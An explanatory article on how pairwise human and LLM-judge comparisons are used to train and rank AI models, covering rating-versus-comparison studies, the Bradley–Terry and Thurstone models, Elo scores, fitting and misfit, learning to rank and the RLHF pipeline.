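# Pairwise comparisons as a way to learn what people want from AI outputs, and how noise, cycles and gaming break them

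## What a pairwise comparison asks, and why it is used instead of a rating

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two things is better. Developers of AI systems collect these judgements to learn what people want from a system's outputs, because many qualities that matter in an answer, such as clarity or tact, are much easier to recognise than to write down as rules. Psychologists have also used the method, which predates computers, to measure attitudes, and chess federations have used it to rate players.

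Suppose a user of a chatbot types, "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." This request is the prompt. The language model behind the chatbot writes two answers, or responses. Response A takes four short sentences and a comparison with waves at the beach. Response B is a full page on how air molecules scatter short wavelengths of light. A rater, meaning the person who judges responses, reads both and picks A. That is the whole event, and all it leaves behind is the prompt, the two texts and the letter A. (Sometimes another language model does the rater's job. The usual name for it is an LLM judge.)

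Developers gather thousands of these choices to train models or to rank finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit a neural network, the reward model, to the choices so that it gives each response a single numerical score, with higher scores for the kind of response that raters picked. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy towards responses that scored well. For rankings, raters compare responses from pairs of models over many prompts, and a statistical method turns the wins and losses into a ranking, as on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

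The American psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied the theory in 1927 and called it the law of comparative judgement. It grew out of his work in psychophysics, the study of how people sense things like weight and brightness. He supposed that the same object makes a slightly different impression on a person each time, so a person's ranking of two objects will sometimes reverse if they are nearly equal, but rarely if they are very unequal. How often one object beats another therefore measures the distance between them, without anyone having to assign a number. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a related model with a more convenient formula, which became a standard way to fit a reward model to choices.

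### The case against ratings

The obvious alternative to a pairwise comparison is a rating, which is a number that a rater gives to one response, such as four out of five. The case for using comparisons instead assumes that people find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to judge how good one response is, that their comparisons are more consistent than their ratings, and that the resulting choices contain the information training needs.

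Time is the closest measure of how easy a judgment is, and the results are mixed. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people judge how well captions fitted images. A rating took 10.2 seconds on average and a comparison about 9.5, which is not a significant difference, although the paper's abstract calls comparison faster. A comparison requires roughly twice the reading, which offsets any time the rater saves in deciding. The same paper cites an experiment with paintings in which comparing cut the average time by 60%.

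Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, also worked with paintings but got the opposite result. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 works on five qualities, first by rating them from 1 to 5 and then by comparing them in pairs. The median time was 12 to 46 seconds per painting for ratings, depending on the expert, and 21 to 28 seconds per pair for comparisons. In total, the ratings took about 7 hours and the comparisons about 108, because there were many more pairs than paintings. The 50 paintings in each genre make 1,225 possible pairs, of which the researchers used 612. When a prompt has only two responses, one comparison replaces two ratings, but five responses make ten pairs. Comparing is easier in that the rater does not have to invent a scale, but whether it is faster depends on how many items there are and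 how long they take to read.

The argument that comparisons are more consistent than ratings rests on the fact that people use rating scales differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both think A is better than B, but Ana rates them 5 and 4 while Ben rates them 3 and 2. They agree when they compare the two, but if Ana rates only B and Ben rates only A, B wins by 4 to 3. The painting experts also used the scale differently: one expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of ratings at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs that the expert had also compared directly. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs by the converted ratings and 42.4% by direct comparison. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.306 for the converted ratings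 and 0.373 for the direct comparisons. The gap was similar for whole rankings (0.697 for ratings and 0.795 for comparisons on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1), though each ranking by comparison drew on many more judgements. The experts always rated the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

The gain in agreement nearly disappears with professional translators. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three translators judge each machine translation in three ways: marking its errors on its own, marking errors with a rival translation alongside, and simply choosing the better of the two. Agreement, again on a scale where 0 is chance (Krippendorff's alpha), was only slightly higher for simple choices than for marking translations on their own, rising from 0.218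 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Marking errors side by side did better, at 0.251 and 0.359. Seeing both texts seems to have helped most when the translators also had to mark what was wrong with them. The researchers estimated that simple choices cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

Song and colleagues had deliberately paired translation systems of similar quality. Minni and colleagues did roughly the opposite. The two items in their pairs were 2.57 points apart on average on a five-point scale, and the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same item, was 95%. When the gap was 1.16 points, agreement fell to 90%. An agreement rate therefore depends on the pairs as much as the method, and a high one may only mean that the comparisons were easy. Agreement is moderate for long and demanding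 AI outputs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and the agreement rate was 71.4%. Agreement was higher on law than on the arts.

Judges can also agree because they share a weakness. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) looked for such a weakness in four open-weight LLM judges of the 2024 generation. They recorded which of two responses to an open-ended question the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the loser in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, with instructions not to change its content. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses, and in about 9% when it rated each alone from 1 to 7. The judges made every comparison in both orders, so position does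 not explain the difference.

The ratings probably held steady partly because they were coarse. On responses that followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave identical ratings 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, and ratings that are usually equal will seldom switch from favouring one response to favouring the other. But coarseness does not fully explain the result. Tripathi and colleagues also paired a response that obeyed three formatting instructions with one that broke some of them in a confident tone. When the confident response broke one or two instructions, the judges' accuracy at comparing dropped sharply, while their ratings still favoured the obedient response about as often as before. The experiment had no human raters, so its 35% figure should not be read as a finding about people.

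### Whether choices contain enough

Pairwise comparisons give a more accurate estimate than ratings only when their noise is low enough to make up for the information they leave out. The ratings of A and B show which is higher, but a choice between A and B doesn't reveal their ratings. A comparison yields only one bit, while a rating on a scale of 100 steps can yield several. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that concluding from this that ratings are better assumes both kinds of judgement suffer from the same random fluctuations. Experiments showed that they do not. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes six of these experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In one, workers either compared taglines in pairs or rated each from 0 to 10. According to *When is it Better to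 Compare than to Score?* (2014), the noise in a single judgement was often considerably higher for ratings.

Ratings also imply different choices from the ones people make when comparing responses directly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model, and had Mechanical Turk workers rate the responses singly from 1 to 7 and compare them in pairs, with ties allowed. The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. Most of the disagreements involved ties. One method gave a tie and the other a winner in 45% of pairs, while the two methods gave opposite winners in only 14.2%.

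Thirteen people did the rating and a different 13 did the comparing, so part of the mismatch must be ordinary disagreement between people. (Zhao and colleagues mistakenly describe the two groups as the same annotators.) When a fourth worker made the same comparisons as three others, the fourth matched their verdict only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by just one side counted as half a match. The rest of the mismatch may be a real effect of asking people to compare rather than rate. In one case, the workers who compared two responses liked one for its density and found the other dull, while those who rated the dense response marked it down for the same density.

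In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same people rate two responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5 and then say which was better and by how much. These preferences correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings had a consistent winner, so the comparisons picked up differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

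The extra detail in ratings made only a small difference in training. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and on pairwise choices, then tested them on RewardBench. This benchmark is itself a set of pairwise comparisons, so it measures only whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. A model trained on plain choices scored 91.5%, or 92.7% when stronger preferences counted for more, and one trained first on ratings and then on choices scored 93.7%.

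The format of the test can decide which training data look better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5 rather than people, and used each model to select the highest-scoring of 64 Alpaca responses to each prompt. When people compared the results with those of a reference model, Alpaca's win rate was 33.9% without selection, 39.2% with ratings-based selection and 45.1% with choice-based selection. When people rated the results instead, ratings-based selection gained about 5 percentage points over Alpaca and choice-based selection about 4, so the advantage of choices disappeared. Choices are enough to train a useful reward model, but the evidence does not show that they are generally better than ratings.

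### What the form of the question changes

The question "Which is better?" leaves much for the task's designer to decide, including whether raters can call a tie. Wang and colleagues didn't allow ties, because they wanted raters to look for small differences instead of staying neutral. Even so, in 22% of the samples the raters' forced choices averaged out to roughly zero, leaving no clear preference, and the researchers dropped those pairs from the training data. Where designers do allow ties, raters use them very differently. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Allowing ties therefore brings back a little of the calibration problem that comparison was meant to avoid.

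Wang and colleagues used a strength scale with six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Agreement on the grade was moderate, at 0.489 on a kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar grades for each pair and removed the pairs where even those three were far apart. Some of that increase is automatic, because the procedure discards disagreement.

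Asking only which output is better overall leaves each rater to decide how to weigh accuracy against style, and two raters may weigh them differently while agreeing about everything else. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues asked separately about brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Comparing had its largest advantage over rating on overall quality and conception, the vaguest of the five, and its smallest on colour. However, separate questions require more judgements, and somebody still has to combine the answers if training requires a single score.

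The order in which the responses are shown is the least visible of these choices. In Wang and colleagues' data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Raters may favour whichever response they read last, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses, which tended to get higher helpfulness ratings too. A proper test of order bias shows the same pair in both orders. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. They found ties in 47.1% of comparisons, against 30.9% for people, and attributed the difference to hedging by the model. But they had instructed the model to name one of the two responses, so these ties appear to have been pairs in which its choice depended on position.

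### What one comparison leaves out

A single choice doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is. In the blue sky example, the rater would have picked A whether B was slightly too long or gibberish, and the recorded choice would have been the same. Thurstone's method recovers how far apart the answers are from how often each one wins over many judgements. A strength scale also recovers this, but only as far as raters agree on what "much better" means.

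The record also does not show whether A was any good. Both responses might be wrong about the sky, with A merely less muddled. More comparisons within the same set do not help, because they place the responses relative to one another, not to an outside standard. To tie their ranking to the 1-to-5 scale, Zhao and colleagues had to go back to the ratings and use the paintings on which the experts agreed most closely as fixed points. Wang and colleagues let raters answer "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless, then excluded those answers from the dataset.

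## How choices become scores: the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual formula for turning win rates into scores. It gives each response one score, and the gap between two scores determines the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other. The scores can be used to predict choices, but developers mostly work backwards from the choices they have to estimate the scores. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the same model for tournament results in 1929, more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry.

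### From odds to scores

Suppose raters prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, which are odds of 3 to 1 in each case. The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain like this, so raters should prefer A to C at odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

If odds always multiply, one number per response is enough to predict the odds for every pair. If we define a response's strength as its odds of beating C, then C has strength 1, B has 3 and A has 9. The odds that one response beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, 9 / (9 + 3), which is 75% again.

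The model's score is the natural logarithm of the strength, which turns ratios into differences. C scores 0, B scores 1.10 and A scores 2.20. With a and b for the scores of A and B, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the logistic function of the difference a − b. It gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2, and it approaches but never reaches 100% as the gap grows. The logarithm of the odds on A is a − b.

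Thurstone's varying impressions lead to a similar formula. If the impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread for every response, the win rate again depends only on the gap between two averages. Replacing the normal curve with a slightly lopsided one, the Gumbel distribution, gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The two formulas rarely differ by much. Thurstone's predicts that A beats C 91% of the time instead of 90%. The relative difference is larger when an upset is very unlikely. In a chain of five responses that each beat the next 75% of the time, the bottom one beats the top one in 1.2% of comparisons under Bradley–Terry and 0.35% under Thurstone.

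### Fitting scores to choices

A developer picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Say three raters compare A and B, and two pick A. If the scores are equal, the probability of those three verdicts is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If A's score is 0.69 higher, A is a 2-to-1 favourite and the probability is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.148, the highest that any gap gives. This probability is called the likelihood, and choosing the scores that maximise it is called maximum likelihood estimation.

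With thousands of comparisons the product becomes tiny, so software adds up logarithms and flips the sign to get a loss to minimise. Each comparison adds −log P(winner beats loser) to the loss, which is 0.13 if the winner's score is ahead by 2, 0.69 if the scores are level and 2.13 if the winner's score is behind by 2. Engineers train reward models on the same loss, but a neural network computes each score from the prompt and the response.

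At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. This suggests finding the best fit by repeatedly raising the scores of responses that have won more often than their current scores predict and lowering those of responses that have won less often. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that methods of this kind converge whenever a finite best fit exists.

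The scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every difference, and so every prediction, unchanged. Statisticians choose a zero by convention, making the scores sum to zero or setting one of them to zero. With a reward model, if raters only compare responses to the same prompt, a developer could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. A reward of 2 for a poem and 1 for an explanation of the sky therefore doesn't show that the poem is better.

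A finite best fit may also fail to exist. If A wins every comparison, raising A's score always improves the likelihood, so the score grows without limit. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that this cannot happen exactly when, however the responses are split into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other. In practice, a small penalty on large scores solves the problem.

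Ford's condition is easy to meet on a leaderboard. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite Chatbot Arena figures of 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. But in a typical training set each response appears in only one comparison, so its record is all wins or all losses, and a separate score for each response would be meaningless. A reward model avoids this problem because one network scores all the responses. Training on one comparison therefore affects its scores for similar texts, including texts that no rater has seen.

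### The Elo scale

Leaderboards often convert the scores to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning, so one unit of Bradley–Terry score is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. In the example, A leads B by 191 points and C by 382. If C's rating is arbitrarily set at 1,000, B's is 1,191 and A's is 1,382. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 10 points to 51.4%, so neighboring models on a leaderboard may be almost evenly matched.

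Elo's system also includes a rule for updating ratings after each game. The winner gains a fixed step multiplied by the difference between the result and the prediction, and the loser loses the same amount. With a step of 32 points, A gains 8 points for beating B, as expected, and loses 24 if B wins. Fang and colleagues note that this amounts to improving the Bradley–Terry likelihood one game at a time. The final ratings therefore depend partly on the order of the games, unlike ratings fitted to all the games at once. A leaderboard can report ratings on the Elo scale without using Elo's update rule.

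### Premises that can fail separately

Now suppose A actually beats C only 75% of the time, the same rate as for the other two pairs, and raters judge each pair 100 times. A wins 150 of its 200 comparisons, B 100 and C 50. The best-fitting scores must reproduce these totals, so they put A 0.756 above B and B 0.756 above C. The predicted win rates are then about 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C, rather than the actual 75% for each. A's predicted wins still total 68 + 82 = 150.

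We should expect misfits like this because the model compresses so much. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and each pair could have its own win rate. The model describes all 45 with only nine numbers, since one of the ten scores can be set arbitrarily. It can do this accurately only if several assumptions hold at once.

The model assumes that each response has one score, regardless of what it is compared with. A cycle would contradict this assumption, because if most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can fit all three preferences. An effect of position would also contradict it. If A beats B 60% of the time when it appears first and 45% when it appears second, the analyst has to give A two scores or add a term for position, as sports statisticians do for home advantage.

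The model also assumes that the win rate depends only on the gap between two scores. If raters compare A with a copy that has one spelling mistake, they might choose the clean version 99% of the time, since the mistake is the only difference. If A and B are evenly matched, the model then predicts that B will also beat the misspelled copy 99% of the time. But raters comparing two quite different explanations will hardly care about one misspelling, and B might win only 52% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, and using a different curve would not correct the prediction. Fang and colleagues explain that score-difference models of this kind all imply strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The 75%, 75%, 75% pattern only just satisfies this condition, and it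 still doesn't fit any curve that keeps rising, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps.

In a milder failure, only the logistic curve is wrong. If A beats C 85% of the time, the odds are 5.7 to 1 instead of the predicted 9 to 1, but a curve that rises more slowly at large gaps could still match all three rates with one score per response. Small errors in the curve's shape are hard to detect. Distinguishing the 91% that Thurstone's model predicts from the 90% that Bradley–Terry predicts would take nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

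Fitting by maximum likelihood also assumes that the judgements are independent. If A's true win rate over B is 75%, then most batches of 100 independent comparisons should give A between 66 and 84 wins. Batches that range from 50 to 95 wins would show that the verdicts within a batch are correlated, perhaps because one rater made them all. The scores may still be roughly right, but their margins of error will be too narrow. Fang and colleagues add that the usual analysis assumes the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to their strengths, so a leaderboard that matches strong models with strong ones already strains that assumption.

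Lastly, the model assumes one population of raters. If output A beats output B 75% of the time, every rater may lean towards A, or three-quarters of them may always choose A and the rest always B. A developer can check the assumption by fitting the scores separately for, say, doctors and patients. If the gaps between scores differ across the groups by more than chance, the pooled scores may describe neither group. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, warn that this assumption could make training on comparisons go wrong when raters have diverse viewpoints.

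### When data fit, and what a misfit recovers

Statisticians who study the model often assume that true scores exist and examine how closely the fitted scores approach them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start instead from the dataset, a collection of records that each contain a prompt, a winner and a loser. The records give a preference rate for every pair that raters compared. These rates fit the model if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number, its strength, so that the odds for each pair equal the ratio of the two strengths.

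Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of making data that always fits the Bradley–Terry model. A developer draws the winner from one pool of responses and, independently, the loser from another. A response's strength is then its frequency among the winners divided by its frequency among the losers. A response that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers for a prompt has strength 3. Data made in other ways can also fit, such as when raters who obey the model judge random pairs. But Pukdee and colleagues prove that any preferences that fit could have come from two such pools.

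A developer could take every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one, without asking any rater, and the Bradley–Terry model would fit the data perfectly. The scores would measure how typical a response is of the strong model. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people judge by anything like a score. Pukdee and colleagues suggest being suspicious of datasets in which someone produced the winner by editing the loser, as in the spelling example.

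When the rates don't fit, training finds the nearest set of rates that does. The measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the true ones. Pukdee and colleagues show that the training loss is, up to constants, the average of this divergence over all pairs, with each pair counting in proportion to how often raters compared it. In the example, all three true rates are 75%, but the scores depend on how the developer divides up the comparisons:

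| Comparisons of A–B, B–C, A–C | Fitted A over B | Fitted B over C | Fitted A over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 68% | 68% | 82% | 263 Elo points |
| 1,000, 1,000, 100 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 357 Elo points |
| 100, 100, 1,000 | 64% | 64% | 76% | 201 Elo points |

The raters have the same preferences in every row. More comparisons in the same proportions would make each answer more precise but would not bring the answers closer together.

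Pukdee and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed the model and one that didn't, then trained on samples from each. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for those that didn't.

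### How much data the fit needs

According to Pukdee and colleagues, the amount of data needed depends on two properties, margin and connectivity. Margin is the gap between the true scores of two responses. If the gap is wide, even a quite inaccurate estimate can rank them correctly. In the simplest case, a single pair, 16 comparisons are enough to put a 75% win rate two standard errors away from an even split, while a 52% win rate requires 2,500.

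Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs link the responses that the developer wants to rank. If two groups of ten responses have hundreds of comparisons within each group but only one between them, the order within each group will be reliable, but the position of one group relative to the other will depend on a single verdict. The definition is more general for a reward model, where connectivity is low if two scoring functions could disagree substantially about the responses that matter and still make nearly the same predictions for the pairs that raters compared.

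In simulations with 16 items, low connectivity consistently came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity fell when the losers were either too easy or too hard to beat. Pukdee and colleagues then trained a simple scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested each version on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the best accuracy, 82.2%. SHP had the smallest margins but the highest connectivity to the test set, and gave 78.4%. The two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had larger margins but much lower connectivity, and gave 74.0% and 74.8%.

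There were only four datasets, and they didn't fit the pattern perfectly. HH-RLHF had about four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but did no better. The correct answers in the test also came from another reward model rather than from people. Still, the results are a reason to check which kinds of comparison a dataset covers, as well as how many pairs it has, and whether those are the kinds a reward model will face.

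A large gap in scores makes two responses easier to rank, but the size of the gap is harder to measure. A response that wins 99% of the time has a score 4.6 higher than its opponent's, and one that wins 99.9% of the time has a score 6.9 higher, yet the two would look much the same after 100 comparisons. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality.

They also question comparing only responses to the same prompt, which leaves no comparisons linking one prompt's responses to another's. In their simulations, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the responses to a single prompt were of similar quality. However, the simulated raters had a score for every response, while a person choosing between a poem and an explanation of the sky may have no stable preference.

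### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. It does not have to predict how often raters prefer A to B. If they are right, many of these misfits would be harmless. For example, if a system writes 500 responses and returns the one with the highest reward, any scores that preserve the order will select the same response.

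On this view the Bradley–Terry loss is one option among several. Sun and colleagues tested a simpler one, an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won or lost its comparison. They used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, in more than 12,000 runs across six language models and two datasets. The classifiers generally did better, although Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

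The raters in these runs were existing reward models with random errors added. The chance of an error was a logistic function of the gap between the two true scores, so the simulated raters obeyed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The experiment shows that another method can compete with Bradley–Terry even when Bradley–Terry's assumptions hold, but not how either method handles human choices that violate them.

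The argument also assumes that true scores exist and that errors become rarer as the gap between them grows. If these assumptions fail, the fit can get even the order wrong. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 99% of the time. A beats both rivals more often than not, and there is no cycle. But after 100 comparisons of each pair, B has 148 wins and A has 102. Because the fit reproduces these totals, it ranks B above A.

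Some uses need accurate gaps between scores as well as the correct order. The Elo gaps on a leaderboard imply win rates, which can't be worked out from the order alone. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, because it raises the average reward. Suppose one policy's responses score 0 half the time and 3 the other half, while another policy's responses always score 1. The first policy averages 1.5 and the second averages 1. If the reward model compresses the 3 to 1.5, the responses are all still in the right order, but the first policy's average falls to 0.75 and training now favours the second.

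Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Dumoulin and colleagues describe the target of this training as each response's original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73% of their combined probability, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Doubling β undoes a uniform doubling of the rewards, but no choice of β can correct reward gaps that are too large in some places and too small in others.

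## Learning to rank, and how comparisons train a language model

A leaderboard scores a fixed list of models, but a reward model scores responses that no rater has seen, so it has to compute each score from the response's content. Learning to rank is the branch of machine learning that trains scoring functions like this, and web search engines have relied on it since the early 2000s.

A toy reward model might look at only two features of an explanation, whether it contains an analogy (1 or 0) and its length in hundreds of words. The score is the sum of the two features, each multiplied by a weight, and both weights start at zero. Suppose two responses explain why the sky is blue. Response A has an analogy and 50 words, so its features are 1 and 0.5. Response B has no analogy and 300 words, so its features are 0 and 3. Both score 0, and the model gives A a 50% chance of winning. When a rater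 picks A, a training step moves the weights in the direction of A's features minus B's, which is 1 and −2.5. If the step makes the weights 0.2 and −0.5, A scores −0.05, B scores −1.5, and the predicted chance that A wins rises to 81%. A third response with an analogy and 200 words now scores −0.8, although no rater has seen it.

That score is partly a guess, because the rater may have liked the analogy and not minded the length. A and B differed in both, so the training step changed both weights. Only more comparisons, of well-chosen pairs, can show whether the rater cared about the analogy, the length or both. The same problem occurs in real reward models, which have billions of weights.

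Sun et al. (2025) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that reward modelling is best understood as Bradley–Terry regression, a 1973 method that predicts each item's strength from its features, rather than as the 1952 method, which estimates a separate strength for each item.

### The same loss in web search

In 2004 Microsoft's researchers and its web search team began working together on the relevance of search results. According to Microsoft's retrospective on the project, *RankNet*, the RankNet algorithm was the first ranking algorithm they produced. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) describes the algorithm, which ranks web pages only against other pages for the same query. The query corresponds to a language model's prompt, and the pages correspond to its responses. The data covered 17,004 queries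 with up to 1,000 pages each, and 569 features described each page.

RankNet trains on pairs of pages but scores each page on its own. Burges and colleagues chose this for speed. Ranking 1,000 pages takes 1,000 scores, whereas a network that took two pages at a time would have to evaluate 499,500 pairs.

For a pair of pages, let o be the first page's score minus the second's, and let T be the target, meaning the probability that the first should rank higher. The loss is

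−T × o + log(1 + e^o)

When the first page is the winner, T is 1 and the expression simplifies to log(1 + e^(−o)). This is −log P(winner beats loser), the standard loss for reward models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained an early language model on human comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they credit learning to rank as the source of their approach.

Though the two systems share a loss, RankNet used a small network that worked from features engineers had designed, while a reward model is a large language model that reads the text itself. RankNet's pairs also came from ratings. People had rated pages from 1 to 5 for relevance, and the page with the higher rating counted as the winner. The formula allows ties by setting T to one half, but including them made almost no difference in a test on artificial data, where accuracy on new pairs was 69.0% without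 ties and 68.8% with them.

Burges and colleagues also used artificial data to test how well a learned score carries over to new items. When a small neural network had generated the true ranking, a network of similar design ordered 82% of new pairs correctly after training on 100 items and 98% after 12,500. A simple weighted sum of the features, like the toy model above, stopped improving at about 90%. When a complicated polynomial had generated the ranking, neither model got past 70%. More data cannot make up for a scoring function too simple to represent what determines the ranking.

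### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

Any of these scoring functions can be trained with several kinds of loss. A pointwise loss penalises the distance between each item's score and its label. A pairwise loss depends on the gap between two items' scores, and a listwise loss depends on the scores of a whole list.

Suppose people have rated two pages 5 and 4. A model that scores them 3 and 2 is off by two points on each, so its squared error, the usual pointwise loss, totals 8. A model that scores them 4.4 and 4.6 has a squared error of only 0.72, but it puts the worse page first. The pairwise loss is lower for the first model, at 0.31 compared with 0.80 for the second. That makes it the more suitable loss when the aim is to order the pages.

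The type of loss doesn't have to match the type of judgement. RankNet used a pairwise loss on ratings, and the classifier that Sun and colleagues tested against Bradley–Terry used a pointwise loss on comparisons.

The best-known listwise loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. With a, b and c for the scores of three responses, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

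P(A, B, C) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c) × e^b / (e^b + e^c)

A longer ranking has one such fraction for each place, and the sum in each fraction covers only the responses not yet placed. With only two responses, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

In the earlier example, A, B and C had strengths of 9, 3 and 1, which are the values of e^a, e^b and e^c. A comes first with probability 9/13, and B then beats C with probability 3/4, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 52%. The ranking B, A, C has a probability of 21%, A, C, B has 17%, and the other three share the remaining 10%. The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B add up to 75%, the same as for a direct comparison under Bradley–Terry. The listwise loss for a rater who answers A, B, C is −log 0.52, or 0.66.

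### What a ranking adds, and what it costs

Rankings can reveal patterns in raters' preferences that separate pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the raters in one group rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second group all six possible rankings are equally common. In both groups, every response beats every other 50% of the time, so the groups look identical if each rater judges only one pair. One full ranking from each rater would tell them apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, cites a proof that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

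Rankings also yield more pairs for the same amount of reading. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and a rater who judged each pair separately would read 72 texts instead of nine. But a rater who sorts nine responses efficiently needs at most 19 comparisons, and the rest of the 36 pairs follow from assuming that the order is consistent.

If a rater made three independent choices between A, B and C with the probabilities above, the choices would form a cycle 11% of the time. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so a researcher who collects only rankings will never see one. When ranking, the rater also has to keep nine texts in mind instead of two, which gets harder as the texts get longer.

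### From rankings to a trained model

OpenAI's researchers used both formats in the projects that established RLHF for language models. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected pairwise comparisons to train a model that summarised Reddit posts. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues collected rankings to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed general instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The models are long obsolete, but Raheja and Pochhi still describe the sequence of steps used to train them as standard.

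Training starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good examples. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote demonstrations of how to respond, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. For the summaries, the examples were ones that Reddit users had already written for their own posts.

The developers then sample several responses to each prompt and ask raters to judge them. Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries from the current policy, the starting model, the original posters and other models. To speed up collection, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses at a time, across 33,000 prompts. They split each ranking into every possible pair, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and recorded the winner and loser of each pair.

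To make the reward model, the developers copy the starting model and replace its last layer, which gives next-word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They train it on the pairs with the RankNet loss. For the summaries, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the network's size raised it by about 1.8%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so both teams shifted the scores to make the human-written examples average 0.

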